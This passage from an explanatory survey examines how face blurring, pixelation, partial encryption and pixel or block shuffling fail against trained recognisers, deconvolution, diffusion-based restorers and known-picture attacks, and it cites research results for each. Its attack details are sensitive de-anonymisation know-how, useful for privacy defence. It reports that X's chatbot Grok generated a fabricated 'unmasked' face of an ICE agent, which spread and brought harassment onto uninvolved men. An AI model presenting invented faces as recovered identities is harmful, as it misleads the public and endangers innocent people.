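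P3 is a photo-sharing system that encrypts only part of each picture. The JPEG format divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block with 64 numbers, one for its average brightness and 63 for progressively finer patterns. P3 encrypts the average and any other number larger than a threshold, and replaces them with the threshold value in the public copy. The smaller numbers stay readable, so a lower threshold hides more. P3's designers recommended a threshold of 10 to 20.

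McPherson and colleagues trained a network on the numbers that P3 leaves unencrypted, without breaking the encryption. The network identified 40% of faces at a threshold of 20 and was still about 90 times better than chance at a threshold of 1, the strictest that P3 allows. P3's designers had considered the system private because standard face detection and recognition programs failed on the public copies, but this tested only naive recognition.

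### What the attacker has to know

McPherson's attacker knew the method. Hao, Güera and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Analysis of Face Obscuration*, varied that knowledge across eight methods, using two standard network designs on FaceScrub's 530 people. They scaled the faces to 128 × 128 pixels and compared three attackers:

- one who trains only on clear pictures;
- one who also trains on protected pictures, but from other methods;
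- one who trains on clear pictures and on pictures protected by the same method at the same strength.

The figures below are top-1 accuracy for a ResNet50 network, which scored 88 to 89% on clear faces. Random guessing would score about 0.2%.

| Protection | Clear pictures only | Plus other methods | Plus the same method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, 15 pixels wide | 21.9% | 77.3% | 84.7% |
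| Gaussian blur, 35 pixels wide | 0.9% | 43.0% | 79.8% |
| Mosaic, 5-pixel blocks | 20.8% | 60.6% | 88.4% |
| Mosaic, 15-pixel blocks | 0.3% | 0.8% | 64.3% |
| Mosaic, 35-pixel blocks | 0.2% | 0.5% | 32.3% |

The retrained network identified four in five faces after the 35-pixel blur, although the blur appears to work almost perfectly in the test with clear pictures. By OpenCV's rule, the blur's σ is about 5.6 pixels. On a 128-pixel face, it keeps 55% of the strength of a wave of 4 cycles per face and 9% at 8 cycles, so a good deal of coarse detail survives.

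Training on similar methods helps an attacker recognise blurred faces. The second attacker's training set included median blur, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood and looks much like Gaussian blur. Nothing in the set resembled a coarse mosaic, and the training was useless against one. An attacker facing a mosaic has to train on mosaics, but that is hardly an obstacle when the block size is visible in the picture.

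Once trained on P3, the same two networks identified 58% and 68% of faces at a threshold of 10, compared with 31% for McPherson's simpler network. Hao and colleagues had more training pictures, so the networks do not account for the whole difference. Still, the 2016 scores clearly understated what a better-equipped attacker could do. Of the eight methods, only the three based on k-Same kept accuracy below 10%.

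In *A Framework for Evaluating Image Obfuscation under Deep Learning-Assisted Privacy Attacks*, Tekli, Al Bouna and colleagues varied how many of the people the attacker knows. They collected 60 photographs each of 854 celebrities, kept five of each person for testing, shrank all of them to 64 × 64 pixels and applied a Gaussian blur with σ = 5. At that size the blur is strong and keeps only 15% of the amplitude of a wave of 4 cycles per face. They counted a person as identified if the network named them correctly in two of the five test pictures.

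An attacker with pictures of 100 of the celebrities identified 81 people, and one with pictures of all 854 identified 692. The network identified about 81% of the known people in both cases, so within this range a longer list of names did not make each person harder to identify. Tekli and colleagues conclude that the danger grows with the attacker's knowledge, which is true of the total number of people identified.

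They also compared this attack with one that first sharpens the face and then applies a recogniser trained on clear pictures. With all 854 people known, it identified only 135. They attribute this to the recogniser being trained on genuine clear faces but tested on restored ones, so training it on restored faces should narrow the gap. Hao and colleagues found a similar gap for their strongest blur, with 37% accuracy after restoration and 80% without it, though their restoring network had never seen the people in the test.

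The attacker does not need to know the exact strength of the blur either. In another test with 100 people, Tekli and colleagues trained each network on one blur strength and tested it on seven. A network trained on clear pictures and the strongest blur identified 46% of faces on average, against 1% by chance. Accuracy fell steadily as the victim's blur became stronger than the training blur, and adding clear pictures to the training set helped most when the victim's blur was weaker. Training on a medium strength gave the best results overall, so it is a good choice for an attacker who does not know the strength.

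### Known people, labelled pictures and newer recognisers

All these networks had been trained on pictures of the people they identified. McPherson's network would also have assigned one of its 530 names to a stranger's face. Tekli and colleagues added a category for "others", but trained it on only 800 pictures.

Hao and colleagues tried to lift the restriction with a second experiment, in which a network decides whether a protected face and a clear face belong to the same person. They measured the probability that the network rates a matching pair as more alike than a non-matching pair, where 0.5 is chance. With ResNet50, the attacker who knew only clear faces scored 0.62 on the 35-pixel blur, and the one who knew the method scored 0.96. On the coarsest mosaic, they scored 0.51 and 0.78. The paper describes this as recognising unseen people, but the training and test pictures came from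 the same 530 people, so the experiment doesn't show how well such a network works on people outside its training data.

The attacker also needs labelled pictures, and in most of these experiments had at least 55 per person. *Protego* (2025) proposes changes to photographs that mislead face search engines. It says that retraining on protected faces may weaken this protection, but that the manual labelling required is impractical for large search engines. That is plausible for a company that indexes millions of strangers. The need for labels gives no protection from someone with a list of 30 colleagues and their holiday photographs, or from a social network, which already has its users' faces with names attached.

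The photographs may have made the task easier. Gross and colleagues used frontal portraits from a controlled collection. FaceScrub's photographs are more varied, but McPherson and colleagues split them at random between training and testing, and Hao and colleagues split each person's pictures between the two sets. Photographs of a celebrity at one premiere can therefore end up in both sets, and a network could match the light, hairstyle and backdrop they share as well as the face. This might explain part of the most surprising score in Hao's table, the 32% for 35-pixel blocks, which leave only nine blocks in the whole picture.

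More recent recognisers do not overcome pixelation by themselves. In *FairDeFace*, Moosavi Khorzooghi, Thota and colleagues (2025) pixelated 224-pixel faces at a sixteenth of their resolution, apparently the same 14 by 14 grid that McPherson and colleagues used. They ran the images through ArcFace and trained a simple classifier on the resulting embeddings. The classifier identified 1% of the pixelated faces, and 4% when it only had to choose among people of the same race and gender. The corresponding figures for clear faces were 83% and 85%.

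The 2016 network, though nominally much weaker, had identified 58% of faces at that coarseness. But McPherson and colleagues had about 115 training pictures per person, while *FairDeFace* had 20 or fewer. The face detector in *FairDeFace* also found a face in only 46% of the pixelated pictures, which may have spoilt some embeddings. The most important difference is probably that ArcFace itself was never trained on mosaics. If its embeddings lack the information in the blocks, no classifier that uses them can recover it. The low scores therefore apply to an attacker who uses a ready-made recogniser unchanged, and an attacker who retrains the whole network on mosaics could do much better.

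## Restoring a blurred or pixelated face

A recogniser trained on protected faces gives an attacker only a name. To get a picture, the attacker has to restore the face.

Restoration methods use different information. Deconvolution needs only the blur's formula, while optimisation needs a working copy of the software that applied the blur. Learned restorers also use knowledge of what faces look like.

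### Deconvolution

The simplest deconvolution divides each wave by H(f), the factor by which the blur weakened it. The division also enlarges errors, as in the row of four pixels. On a 224-pixel face with σ = 5, a rounding error at 32 cycles per face grows by a factor of more than 20,000, and fine noise fills the picture.

Engineers avoid this with a filter that Norbert Wiener developed in the 1940s. It multiplies each wave by

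H(f) / (H(f)² + r)

instead of 1/H(f), where r is the ratio of noise power to picture power. When H² is much larger than r, the result is almost the same as plain division. When H² is much smaller, the multiplier shrinks towards zero and the filter leaves the wave out. With r = 0.001 and σ = 5, the filter restores over 99% of a wave's original strength at 8 cycles per face, 87% at 16 and almost nothing at 32. Fine detail in real faces is faint, which makes r larger there, so the cut-off comes sooner.

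The result is sharper than the blurred picture but still soft, and it contains no invented features. The method assumes the blur is a plain weighted average, but real software also rounds values, pads the edges of the picture and blends the blurred region into its surroundings.

### Searching for a picture that blurs to the same result

Mahloujifar and colleagues handled these complications by copying the software exactly. Their search starts from a picture of random noise, blurs it with the copied software and measures how much the result differs from the attacker's blurred picture. It then uses calculus to find how to change each pixel to reduce that difference, makes a small change and repeats the process 5,000 times. For faces, they ran the search 30 times and averaged the results. Averaging probably helps because the runs differ only in details that the blurred picture doesn't determine.

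Rounding obstructs this search because it usually erases the effect of a tiny change to a pixel, so the calculation gives no direction in which to improve. Mahloujifar and colleagues kept the rounding when they compared pictures but ignored it when they calculated directions. This allows the search to proceed, but it cannot bring back detail that rounding has erased.

They assumed that the attacker knows the software, its settings and the exact region it blurred. They intended this as a worst case, but noted that some dataset publishers release their blurring code.

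Recovery was measured on handwritten digits, photographs of house numbers from Google Street View and 400 licence plates, to avoid identifying real people. A program trained on clear pictures tried to read each picture before and after the search.

| Pictures | Protection | Read correctly before | Read correctly after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Lighter blur | 47.8% | 79.8% |
| Handwritten digits | Stronger blur | 12.9% | 58.8% |
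| Handwritten digits | 4 × 4 mosaic | 23.5% | 23.4% |
| House numbers | Lighter blur | 56.8% | 84.2% |
| House numbers | Stronger blur | 29.6% | 55.4% |
| House numbers | 4 × 4 mosaic | 25.9% | 25.9% |
| Licence plate characters | Lighter blur | 35% | 88% |
| Licence plate characters | Stronger blur | 26% | 60% |
| Licence plate characters | 4 × 4 mosaic | 24.6% | 24.6% |

The plate reader scored 22% even when the mosaic reduced the whole plate to a single colour. Mahloujifar and colleagues suggest this is because it learnt from European plates, which have a fixed structure. The 24.6% for the 4 × 4 mosaic and the 26% for the stronger blur before the search are therefore close to the score for no information.

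On the plates, the mosaic is much coarser than the lighter blur. On a plate 300 pixels wide and 75 high, that blur would have a radius of about 6 pixels, while each mosaic block would be 75 pixels wide. The plate would then be only four blocks across, too few to keep seven characters apart. The plate results show that an attacker can reverse a mild blur, but they do not show that a mosaic is safer than a similarly coarse blur.

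The digit results do not carry over directly to faces either. For the lighter blur on digits, Mahloujifar and colleagues set the radius to a tenth of the picture's diagonal, a setting researchers had earlier used to blur faces in ImageNet, a large collection of training pictures. By the same arithmetic as before, only waves of up to about 3 cycles across a square picture survive this blur and the rounding. That is enough to tell a 3 from a 7, but well below the band that people rely on for faces.

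Mahloujifar and colleagues also trained classifiers directly on protected digits with their correct labels. The classifiers correctly identified 98% of handwritten digits after the lighter blur and 96% after the stronger one. They identified 84% after the 4 × 4 mosaic, compared with 23% for the search, and 51% after a 2 × 2 mosaic. On house numbers, accuracy fell to 55% for the 4 × 4 mosaic and 24% for the 2 × 2 mosaic. Always guessing the most common house-number digit would probably score about 20%.

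They call this test weaker than restoration because the classifier only has to choose among ten digits, and elsewhere they call it stronger because it assumes that the attacker has labelled examples. Both descriptions are fair. The 4 × 4 mosaic of a handwritten digit could hardly be restored at all, but the classifier still identified the digit five times out of six.

### Several frames of a pixelated video

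Video can reduce the number of pictures that fit a mosaic. In the four-pixel example, 11,651 rows of pixels fit the mosaic (30, 30, 160, 160). Suppose the face moves one pixel to the right in the next frame while the blocks stay in place. The row (10, 50, 200, 120) becomes (120, 10, 50, 200), and its mosaic is (65, 65, 125, 125). Only 61 rows fit both frames.

According to *Restoring Gaussian Blurred Face Images for Deanonymization Attacks* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Cavedon, Foschini and Vigna reconstructed pixelated video in 2011 by using several frames. Their method applied Bayes' rule to look for the most probable original given all the frames. It has no advantage on a still photograph, or on video in which the face keeps exactly the same position and expression under the blocks.

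### How learned restorers work

A learned restorer is trained on pairs of clear and protected faces. The simplest training rule penalises the squared difference between the network's output and the clear face. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) shows that under this rule the best output is the average of all the faces that fit the protected image, weighted by how common each one is. If all 11,651 rows that fit the pixelated row (30, 30, 160, 160) were equally common, the best output would be the pixelated row itself. For a face, the average is a smooth picture without pores, eyelashes or sharp edges.

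Newer restorers generate one sharp face from among the possible ones. Many use a *diffusion model*, which learns to remove noise from pictures. In training, the software mixes a clear face *y* with random noise *ε*:

y_t = √γ_t · y + √(1 − γ_t) · ε

The number γ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step *t* increases, so the picture turns gradually into pure noise. A neural network *f* receives the noisy picture, the blurred face *x* and γ_t, and training adjusts it to predict the noise by reducing

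‖f(x, y_t, γ_t) − ε‖²

To restore a face, the software starts from pure noise. At each step, a neural network uses the blurred face to predict the noise, and the software removes a little of it. Using the blurred face at every step keeps the result consistent with it. Starting from different noise gives a different face, and the results vary more when the blur is stronger.

### Revelio

Zhai and colleagues, at the University of Illinois, built a system called Revelio around such a model. They assume the attacker has a large reference database of named faces. In their experiments, the database held 28,000 photographs of 6,084 celebrities, about five per person.

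Revelio first trains the diffusion model on blurred copies of the whole database. It then restores the victim's face 50 times from different noise. For each attempt, an ordinary face recogniser finds the closest face in the database, and Revelio picks the person matched most often. Finally, it trains the model further on the photographs of that person and restores the victim's face once more.

The test used 97 pictures of 50 people. The database contained other photographs of these people, but not the test pictures. Zhai and colleagues wanted this overlap because diffusion models partly reproduce their training pictures, so a model trained on photographs of someone may supply that person's real features. The share of faces matched to the right person was as follows.

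| Method | Lighter blur | Heavy blur |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recogniser on the blurred face | 38.1% | 0% |
| Recogniser retrained on blurred faces | 60.8% | 51.5% |
| Todt and colleagues' restorer, retrained | 35.0% | 8.0% |
| GFP-GAN, a general face restorer | 26.8% | 1.0% |
| DifFace, a general face restorer | 37.1% | 1.0% |
| PULSE | 0% | 0% |
| Revelio | 100% | 95.9% |

Revelio correctly identified 93 of the 97 faces (95.9%). With so few pictures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 90% to 98%. The random split of celebrity photographs may also have made matching easier, as it may have in the FaceScrub experiments.

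Revelio did much better than the recogniser retrained on blurred faces, whereas Tekli and colleagues found that direct training far outperformed restoring the face first. Tekli's attacker had 55 training pictures of each person, while the retrained recogniser in the Revelio test had five, which may be too few to learn what someone looks like when blurred. Revelio uses an ordinary recogniser that had already learnt to compare clear faces. Its vote over 50 attempts probably helps as well.

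The heavy blur in Revelio is weaker than its 81-pixel *kernel* suggests. The kernel is the square of pixels over which the blur averages, and Zhai and colleagues applied it to pictures 256 pixels wide. It corresponds to a σ of 12.5 pixels, or 5% of the picture's width. Dietlmeier and colleagues blurred surveillance pictures at least two and a half times as strongly, with a radius of an eighth of the face's width. After Revelio's heavy blur, a full-strength wave of up to about 11 cycles across the picture survives the rounding of pixel values, so some of the detail that people rely on most remains in the file.

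Zhai and colleagues expect that more training would reverse stronger blurs too, as long as the blurred picture still depends on the original. This doesn't follow, because a picture can depend on the original and still hold too little information to identify anyone, as a mosaic of one block does. Their experiment shows that a blur of 5% of the width is too weak to prevent recovery, but it doesn't show how strong a blur would have to be.

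#### People who are not in the database

A second test used 97 pictures of 91 people who had no photographs in the database. Revelio can flag such strangers by checking whether its best match is too distant. At the threshold that Zhai and colleagues chose, it flagged 92% of them and would have given the other 8% someone else's name. It also wrongly flagged 12% of the people who were in the database.

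The restored faces of strangers still resembled them. Zhai and colleagues measured the angle between the embeddings of the restored and original faces, where a smaller angle means a closer likeness. The angle averaged 1.50 for the blurred faces, 0.71 for restored faces of people in the database and 0.86 for those of strangers flagged as such. They did not test whether a recogniser could match a stranger's restored face with another photograph of that person. But DifFace reached an angle of 0.88 under the lighter blur, and the recogniser named 37% of its faces correctly. A recogniser might therefore name strangers about that often if its gallery included them, and friends or colleagues might also recognise their restored faces.

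#### Unknown settings and countermeasures

Hiding the strength of the blur gives little protection. Zhai and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate the blur kernel's width from the blurred picture, and its average error was less than one pixel. A model trained for a width of 81 pixels still worked well when the real width differed by up to 6 pixels.

They also changed the usual relation between σ and kernel width, using a kernel 27 pixels wide with σ = 6. The network estimated a width of 39 because the result looked like an ordinary blur of that size, and the model trained for a width of 37 restored the face.

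Next they altered the pictures after applying the lighter blur, which is the harder case for a defender. Rotating the pictures reduced Revelio's accuracy only from 100% to 88%. Adding noise or saving the pictures with JPEG compression reduced it to 0%, and so did replacing the Gaussian blur with one that averages all pixels in a square equally.

These zeros apply to an attacker who has not adapted to the alteration. When Zhai and colleagues trained the model further on pictures that were both blurred and compressed, accuracy rose back to 89%. They didn't test this for added noise or the equal-weight blur. An operator could also choose a different alteration at random for each picture, but Zhai and colleagues recommend covering the whole face with a black or white square instead. They informed several makers of image software, including Apple and Adobe, and suggest that such software warn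 users that Gaussian blur does not anonymise a face.

All the test photographs were sharp, and most showed the face from the front. Zhai and colleagues did not test small faces in a crowd or faces turned sideways, which give a restorer less information.

### When the restored face is the wrong one

A restorer can also produce a sharp, believable picture of the wrong person. Menon and colleagues showed this with PULSE, which enlarges very small pictures of faces. Shrinking a picture averages blocks of pixels, much as pixelating it does.

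Like the method of Mahloujifar and colleagues, PULSE searches for a face that fits, but it adjusts the input to a generator instead of the pixels themselves. The generator, StyleGAN, turns a list of 512 numbers into a realistic face, and PULSE changes the numbers until the face, when shrunk, matches the small picture. Every candidate looks like a photograph of a person. In the most extreme test, PULSE turned pictures of 16 × 16 pixels into ones of 1,024 × 1,024, producing 4,096 pixels for each original one.

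Starting the search from different numbers produced faces of visibly different people, all of which shrank to the same small picture. No one could tell from that picture which face, if any, was right.

The faces still looked convincing. Forty people rated enlarged pictures from 1 to 5, and PULSE averaged 3.60, close to the 3.74 for the real photographs. Its pictures looked better than those made by ordinary smooth enlargement but matched the originals less closely, scoring 22.0 against 23.4 on a standard measure of pixel similarity.

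#### Whose faces a generator prefers

When many faces fit a blurred or pixelated image, the generator's training data influence which one it produces. Menon and colleagues noticed that PULSE handled some faces worse than others when they tried it on pictures outside their test set. They cite an analysis in which 72.6% of the faces StyleGAN generated were white, 13.8% Asian, 10.1% Black and 3.4% Indian.

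They looked for other causes. PULSE sometimes fails to find any face that fits, and it succeeded less often for Black people (79%) than for white people (83%). They considered this gap too small to explain what they had seen, and neither widening the search nor starting it from many more points made a difference. They concluded that StyleGAN itself was the likely source.

In terms of Bayes' rule, StyleGAN supplies the prior. A block's colour depends on both the light and the skin, so the same mosaic may fit people of different skin colours in different light. A generator trained mostly on white faces is therefore more likely to produce a white face, and the restored image is more likely to show someone else when faces like the original person's are rare in the training data.

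#### Many possible faces, few candidates

Menon and colleagues write in the PULSE documentation that their method demonstrates that "face recognition is not possible from low resolution or blurry images". Revelio's results contradict this, as do experiments by McPherson, Hao and others with recognisers trained on protected faces. The claim is mistaken because it counts all possible faces. Millions of imaginary faces may fit a mosaic equally well, but if the person is known to be one of 300 colleagues, only one of those colleagues may fit.

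PULSE still shows why nobody should treat the restored picture itself as evidence. Restoration methods that have no list of candidates often fail to preserve the person's identity. In *Robust ID-Specific Face Restoration via Alignment Learning*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) degraded photographs of 100 people with blur, shrinking, noise and compression, then used ArcFace to compare the restored faces with the originals. For nine methods that worked from the degraded picture alone, the average similarity was between 0.29 and 0.39, where 1 is a perfect match. These scores are equivalent to cosine distances of 0.61 to 0.71, mostly between ArcFace's thresholds for false acceptance rates of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Thresholds vary between versions of ArcFace, but a typical restored face would probably pass a loose check and fail a strict one.

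Later work has not solved this problem. *IConFace* (2026) explains that severe degradation can erase the evidence of a person's identity, so general knowledge of faces is enough to produce a plausible face but not to determine which features were really there. *HDRFace* (2026) reports failures of its own method on inputs that kept only coarse cues, such as the pose. The restored faces looked coherent, but the eyes had shifted slightly and the beard, hair or earrings were wrong.

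Giving the restorer a clear photograph of the person raises the similarity. In the test by Fang and colleagues, three methods that use such a photograph averaged 0.50 to 0.55. This is useful for repairing family photographs, where the owner already knows who is in the picture. An attacker who has to guess who is in the picture gains much less, because the restorer copies identity from whichever photograph it receives, even one of the wrong person.

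The last step of Revelio has the same weakness. It retrains the model on photographs of the person already identified, so the final picture cannot confirm the identification. Retraining improves the likeness only if the identification was correct.

Some search systems for surveillance pictures return a list of candidates instead of one match. The system in *A Step Forward Towards Trustworthy Risk-Aware Facial Retrieval (RA-FR)* (Siddiqui and Rafi, 2026) restores the face first, then returns a longer list when it is less certain. On pictures of 100 film actors, lists of about ten pictures met the target of missing the right person no more than 5% of the time. The 5% limit is guaranteed only if new pictures resemble those used to calibrate the system, and a list of ten also contains people who merely look similar. Siddiqui and Rafi cite the wrongful arrests of Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff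 in the United States as examples of what unreliable face matches can cause.

### The "unmasked" immigration agent

In January 2026 many people mistook an invented face for a recovered one. On 7 January an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. The agent wore a mask in the eyewitness videos. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports that users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to "unmask" the agent, and that a picture of a man without a mask spread within hours, along with the name Steve Grove.

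The Minnesota Star Tribune's *AI image of Alex Pretti's killing is the latest altered photo* (2026) reports that the generated face did not match the agent, whom the newspaper had identified by then. The name was also wrong, and it drew anger toward at least two men who had nothing to do with the shooting.

One was Steven Grove, a gun shop owner in Springfield, Missouri, whom people attacked on Facebook. According to *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026), he resembled the man in the generated pictures. Meta removed his personal Facebook account and rejected his appeal. The other was the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, which said it was monitoring what it believed was a coordinated disinformation campaign. NPR could not establish where the name came from, so the picture may not have started the rumour, but it gave people a face to attach to the name.

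Grok could not have recovered the agent's face because a mask covered it, so the pixels there show cloth. Apart from a hint of the jaw's outline, those pixels would have been much the same whoever wore the mask. Giancarlo Fiorella of the investigative group Bellingcat, quoted in CP24's *Here's how AI enhanced photos created fake news surrounding the Minnesota shootings* (2026), explains that such a tool fills in the missing part from pictures of other people. A solid box that software draws over a face also leaves the covered part out of the image.

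The pixels of a blurred face do depend on the person, so a restorer trained on that kind of blur can restore it correctly, as Revelio usually did. General enhancement tools lack that training and also add false detail to blurry pictures. After federal agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis later that month, someone used AI to sharpen a frame from a bystander's video, and the result showed an agent without a head. Other users tried to enhance blurry footage of a weapon, but according to CP24 the sharpened images did not match the weapon in the official photograph.

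A restored face can be checked by blurring it in the same way and comparing the result with the blurred original. If the two clearly differ, the restoration is wrong. If they match, it may still be wrong, since the different people that PULSE generated from one small picture would all have passed this check. The masked part of the agent's face could not be checked this way, because almost any face could have been under the cloth.

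## Shuffling blocks and pixels

Shuffling only moves pixels, unlike blurs and mosaics, which average them. *Block permutation* cuts the face into equal squares and moves each square to a new place. Todt and colleagues cut faces 224 pixels wide into 49 blocks of 32 × 32 pixels and rearranged them the same way in every picture. They included this method to check that their attack worked, because it is obviously reversible.

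*Pixel relocation* moves single pixels instead. Cichowski and Czyzewski proposed it in 2011 for surveillance video, where an operator might later need to see a face. A secret key sets the new positions, and anyone with the key can put the pixels back. The method protects people only as long as nobody can work out the order without the key.

### One known picture can reveal the order

There are 49 × 48 × … × 1 ways to arrange 49 blocks, or about 6 × 10^62. A computer that tried a billion billion orders a second would need about 2 × 10^37 years to try them all. KV-Cloak scrambles the data a language model stores about a user's text, and its designers cited the number of possible orders as a barrier to guessing, according to *When Shuffling Fails* (2026). The paper demonstrates an attack that recovers the text without guessing the order.

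The number of orders matters only to an attacker who has to guess. An attacker with one clear picture and its shuffled version can look for each clear block among the shuffled ones, which takes at most 49 × 49 = 2,401 comparisons. In the four-pixel example, the row (10, 50, 200, 120) became (200, 10, 120, 50), and comparing the two rows shows where each value went. An attacker can get such a pair by uploading a photograph to any website that shuffles them. If the operator uses the same key for other pictures, the attacker can restore all of them exactly.

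This works only if the blocks differ from each other. *Learning Unbiased Permutations via Flow Matching* (2026) describes a test on pictures of handwritten digits cut into 16 squares. A typical picture could be reassembled perfectly in 5,040 ways, because swapping two blank squares changes nothing. Photographs of faces rarely contain identical blocks, except in a plain background, and a second pair would usually show where those go.

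Single pixels often share a value, so pixel relocation takes slightly more work. A grey picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels but only 256 possible values. One pair therefore narrows each pixel's new position to about 196 candidates on average, and a second pair usually leaves one or two. Li and Lo (2009), in *Optimal quantitative cryptanalysis of permutation-only multimedia ciphers against plaintext attacks*, give the general rule. For a picture of M × N pixels with L possible values, an attacker needs about

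log_L(MN)

pairs, rounded up, whatever the method of choosing the order. For the 224-pixel picture this gives two. The number of possible orders for its pixels has more than 214,000 digits.

An attacker who can choose the pictures to be shuffled can remove the remaining doubt. In one picture, every pixel's grey value is its column number, and in another it is its row number. After shuffling, the two values at any position give the column and row that the pixel came from.

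Real photographs are harder to recover than this suggests, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Li and Lo tested their attack on a harder scheme, which shuffles the individual bits of a 256 × 256 picture. A bit has only two possible values, so each pair halves the candidate positions, and the rule requires about 19 pairs. With 20 pairs, they recovered only 36% of the pixels exactly, but most of the picture was visible because many of the wrong pixels had nearly the right value and viewers easily ignore scattered errors.

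### Which networks can undo a shuffle

Todt and colleagues attacked both methods in two ways. The first matched pixel colours between clear and shuffled training pictures to work out how the pixels had been moved, then moved them back. On block permutation, this restored recognition accuracy to the level of clear images. The second used their general restorer, a neural network trained on pairs of clear and shuffled pictures, and came close to the same level.

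Pix2Pix, the general image translation network that Hao and colleagues had used for restoration, could not reverse block permutation. Neither could a version of Todt and colleagues' network with only convolutional layers. The results for pixel relocation were similar. A developer who tested either method with Pix2Pix alone would have concluded that the method protects faces well.

A convolutional layer computes each output from a small window of neighbouring inputs, using the same weights at every position. This suits a blur, where the useful information lies nearby and one rule works everywhere. Undoing a block permutation takes a different rule for each position, because the top-left block might have to come from the bottom row and the block beside it from the far right. Stacking layers widens the window but still applies the same weights everywhere. Pix2Pix also carries fine detail to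 its output through shortcuts that connect each position to the same position, but in a shuffled picture that detail belongs somewhere else.

A *linear layer* gives every output its own weight for every input, however far apart they are. To recover the first pixel of the row (200, 10, 120, 50), it computes

0 × 200 + 1 × 10 + 0 × 120 + 0 × 50 = 10

and it recovers the other three with different weights. Any fixed shuffle has an exact inverse of this kind, with a single 1 for each output and zeros elsewhere.

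Linear layers need a lot of memory. A colour picture 224 pixels square holds 150,528 values, so a layer connecting each of them to the same number of outputs would have about 23 billion weights. Todt and colleagues therefore used one linear layer in the middle of the network, after convolutional layers and a step that shrinks the picture to a quarter of its width. The shrinking loses some detail, which probably explains why the network performed slightly worse than the first attack.

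Shuffling works better against people than against software. Todt and colleagues asked 98 people whether a protected and a clear photograph showed the same person, and gave face recognition software the same task with the protected photographs restored. Of the eleven protection methods, block permutation was the only one on which the software did much better than the people.

### A new random order for every picture

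A method could also shuffle each picture in a new random order and then discard that order. A known pair would then reveal the order for only that picture, and a network would have no fixed order to learn. The amount of protection depends on the size of the pieces.

Shuffling single pixels, with every order equally likely, removes the shape of the face and leaves only the number of pixels of each colour. Two faces with the same colour counts are impossible to tell apart after shuffling. The counts still give hints about skin, hair and clothing, but they change with the lighting and the background.

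Shuffling blocks leaves much more of a face intact than shuffling single pixels, because everything inside a block stays in order. A block of 32 × 32 pixels can show most of an eye or a recognisable scar. A program can also put the picture back together by comparing the right edge of each block with the left edges of the others and joining those that fit best, since neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours. According to *Security Evaluation for Block Scrambling-Based Image Encryption Including JPEG Distortion* (2018), a program of this kind correctly assembled a puzzle of 30,745 pieces in 2016, each 28 × 28 pixels. A face cut into 49 slightly larger blocks should be much easier to reassemble, although smooth skin gives fewer clues than a varied scene.

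*An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key* (2022) reports that a shuffled image is harder to reassemble when its blocks are many and small, when it is compressed and when it has little colour. Cutting the same face into 8 × 8 squares gives 784 pieces with very short edges. Some schemes also rotate blocks, invert their brightness or swap their colour channels. *StyleGAN Encoder-Based Attack for Block Scrambled Face Images* (2022) reports that one such scheme generally resisted both traditional puzzle solvers and networks trained on pairs.

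Shuffling the pixels inside each block as well as the blocks themselves doesn't necessarily protect a picture. *A Jigsaw Puzzle Solver-based Attack on Block-wise Image Encryption for Privacy-preserving DNNs* (2022) proposes an attack that uses the similarity between blocks to undo the pixel shuffling, then assembles the blocks. Researchers had previously considered pictures shuffled this way safe from puzzle solvers.

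An attacker can also use knowledge of where the parts of a face belong, since a block that shows an eye belongs in the upper half. Two studies explored this idea on data that a vision network computes from each patch of a picture, which a user's device might send to a server in shuffled order. *Position Matters* (2026) found that random shuffling consistently worsened the results of a convolutional network that restores the pictures, and argues that predicting each patch's position would recover the quality. In *DRAG* (2025), shuffling also made the restored pictures worse, but some kept key features of the originals even though the attacker did not know the order. Vision networks of this kind usually add position information to each patch before processing it, so the patches may be easier to place than blocks of plain pixels.

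### Random changes other than shuffling

In *Local Features Meet Stochastic Anonymization*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024) extend the argument for fresh randomness beyond shuffling. They argue that restoration networks succeed because the same clear image always produces the same protected image, and that a network cannot learn a mapping that keeps changing. They want to make pictures that face recognition software can recognise but people cannot, for services that verify users by their faces.

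The method first removes the coarse detail of the face. It keeps fine detail in the most important regions, such as the eyes, and fills the rest with random colours. It then adds random noise over many rounds, adjusting the picture so that several face recognisers still match it to the original.

To test their method, Liu and colleagues trained a separate restorer for it and for each of four other methods, using 1.3 million faces. They compared the restored and original pictures with SSIM, a similarity score where 1 means identical. On one test collection their method scored 0.45 and the others 0.52 to 0.79, so their pictures were the hardest to restore. On another collection the difference was small, with their method at 0.48 and the next best at 0.50. The restorer mostly produced an average face.

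Randomness explains only part of this result. The score rose from 0.45 to 0.60 without the random fill, and to 0.57 without the noise. But it rose most, to 0.62, when Liu and colleagues left out the filter, which deletes coarse detail and involves no randomness.

Six ordinary face recognisers matched the protected pictures to the originals 94% of the time on average. An attacker with a gallery of clear photographs could therefore probably identify the person without restoring the picture, although the test compared each protected picture with the photograph it was made from, not with another photograph of the same person.

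### Restoring a shuffled face without the key

The attack in *GAN-Invert* (Kashyap and Ali, 2026) worked against the shuffling method VisualMixer without the victim's key. VisualMixer shuffles pixels within small regions, which are larger where the face is smooth and smaller where it has texture. The attacker knows the method but not the random seed or strength the victim used, and makes training pairs by protecting public photographs with a different key.

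Kashyap and Ali trained a restorer on these pairs with four goals. The restored face should match the clear one in its pixels, in the features that ArcFace extracts, and in attributes such as age and expression, and it should look real to a second network trained to spot fakes. They used 30,000 celebrity photographs of 6,217 people, and no one in the test appeared in the training set. The gallery contained 1,000 people, in different photographs from the ones under attack.

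They tested ten methods, including some that edit the face with a generator. On average, ArcFace identified about 20% of the protected faces before restoration and 87% after. The table shows six of the ten methods.

| Method | What it does | Protected | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualMixer | Shuffles pixels within regions | 16.5% | 93.8% |
| PRO-Face C | Obscures the face, then adds back cues such as expression | 22.3% | 94.5% |
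| Identity Transformers | Changes the identity using a password | 20.4% | 91.9% |
| Diff-Privacy | Redraws the face with a diffusion model | 20.1% | 82.2% |
| RiDDLE | Changes the identity using a password | 18.8% | 80.0% |
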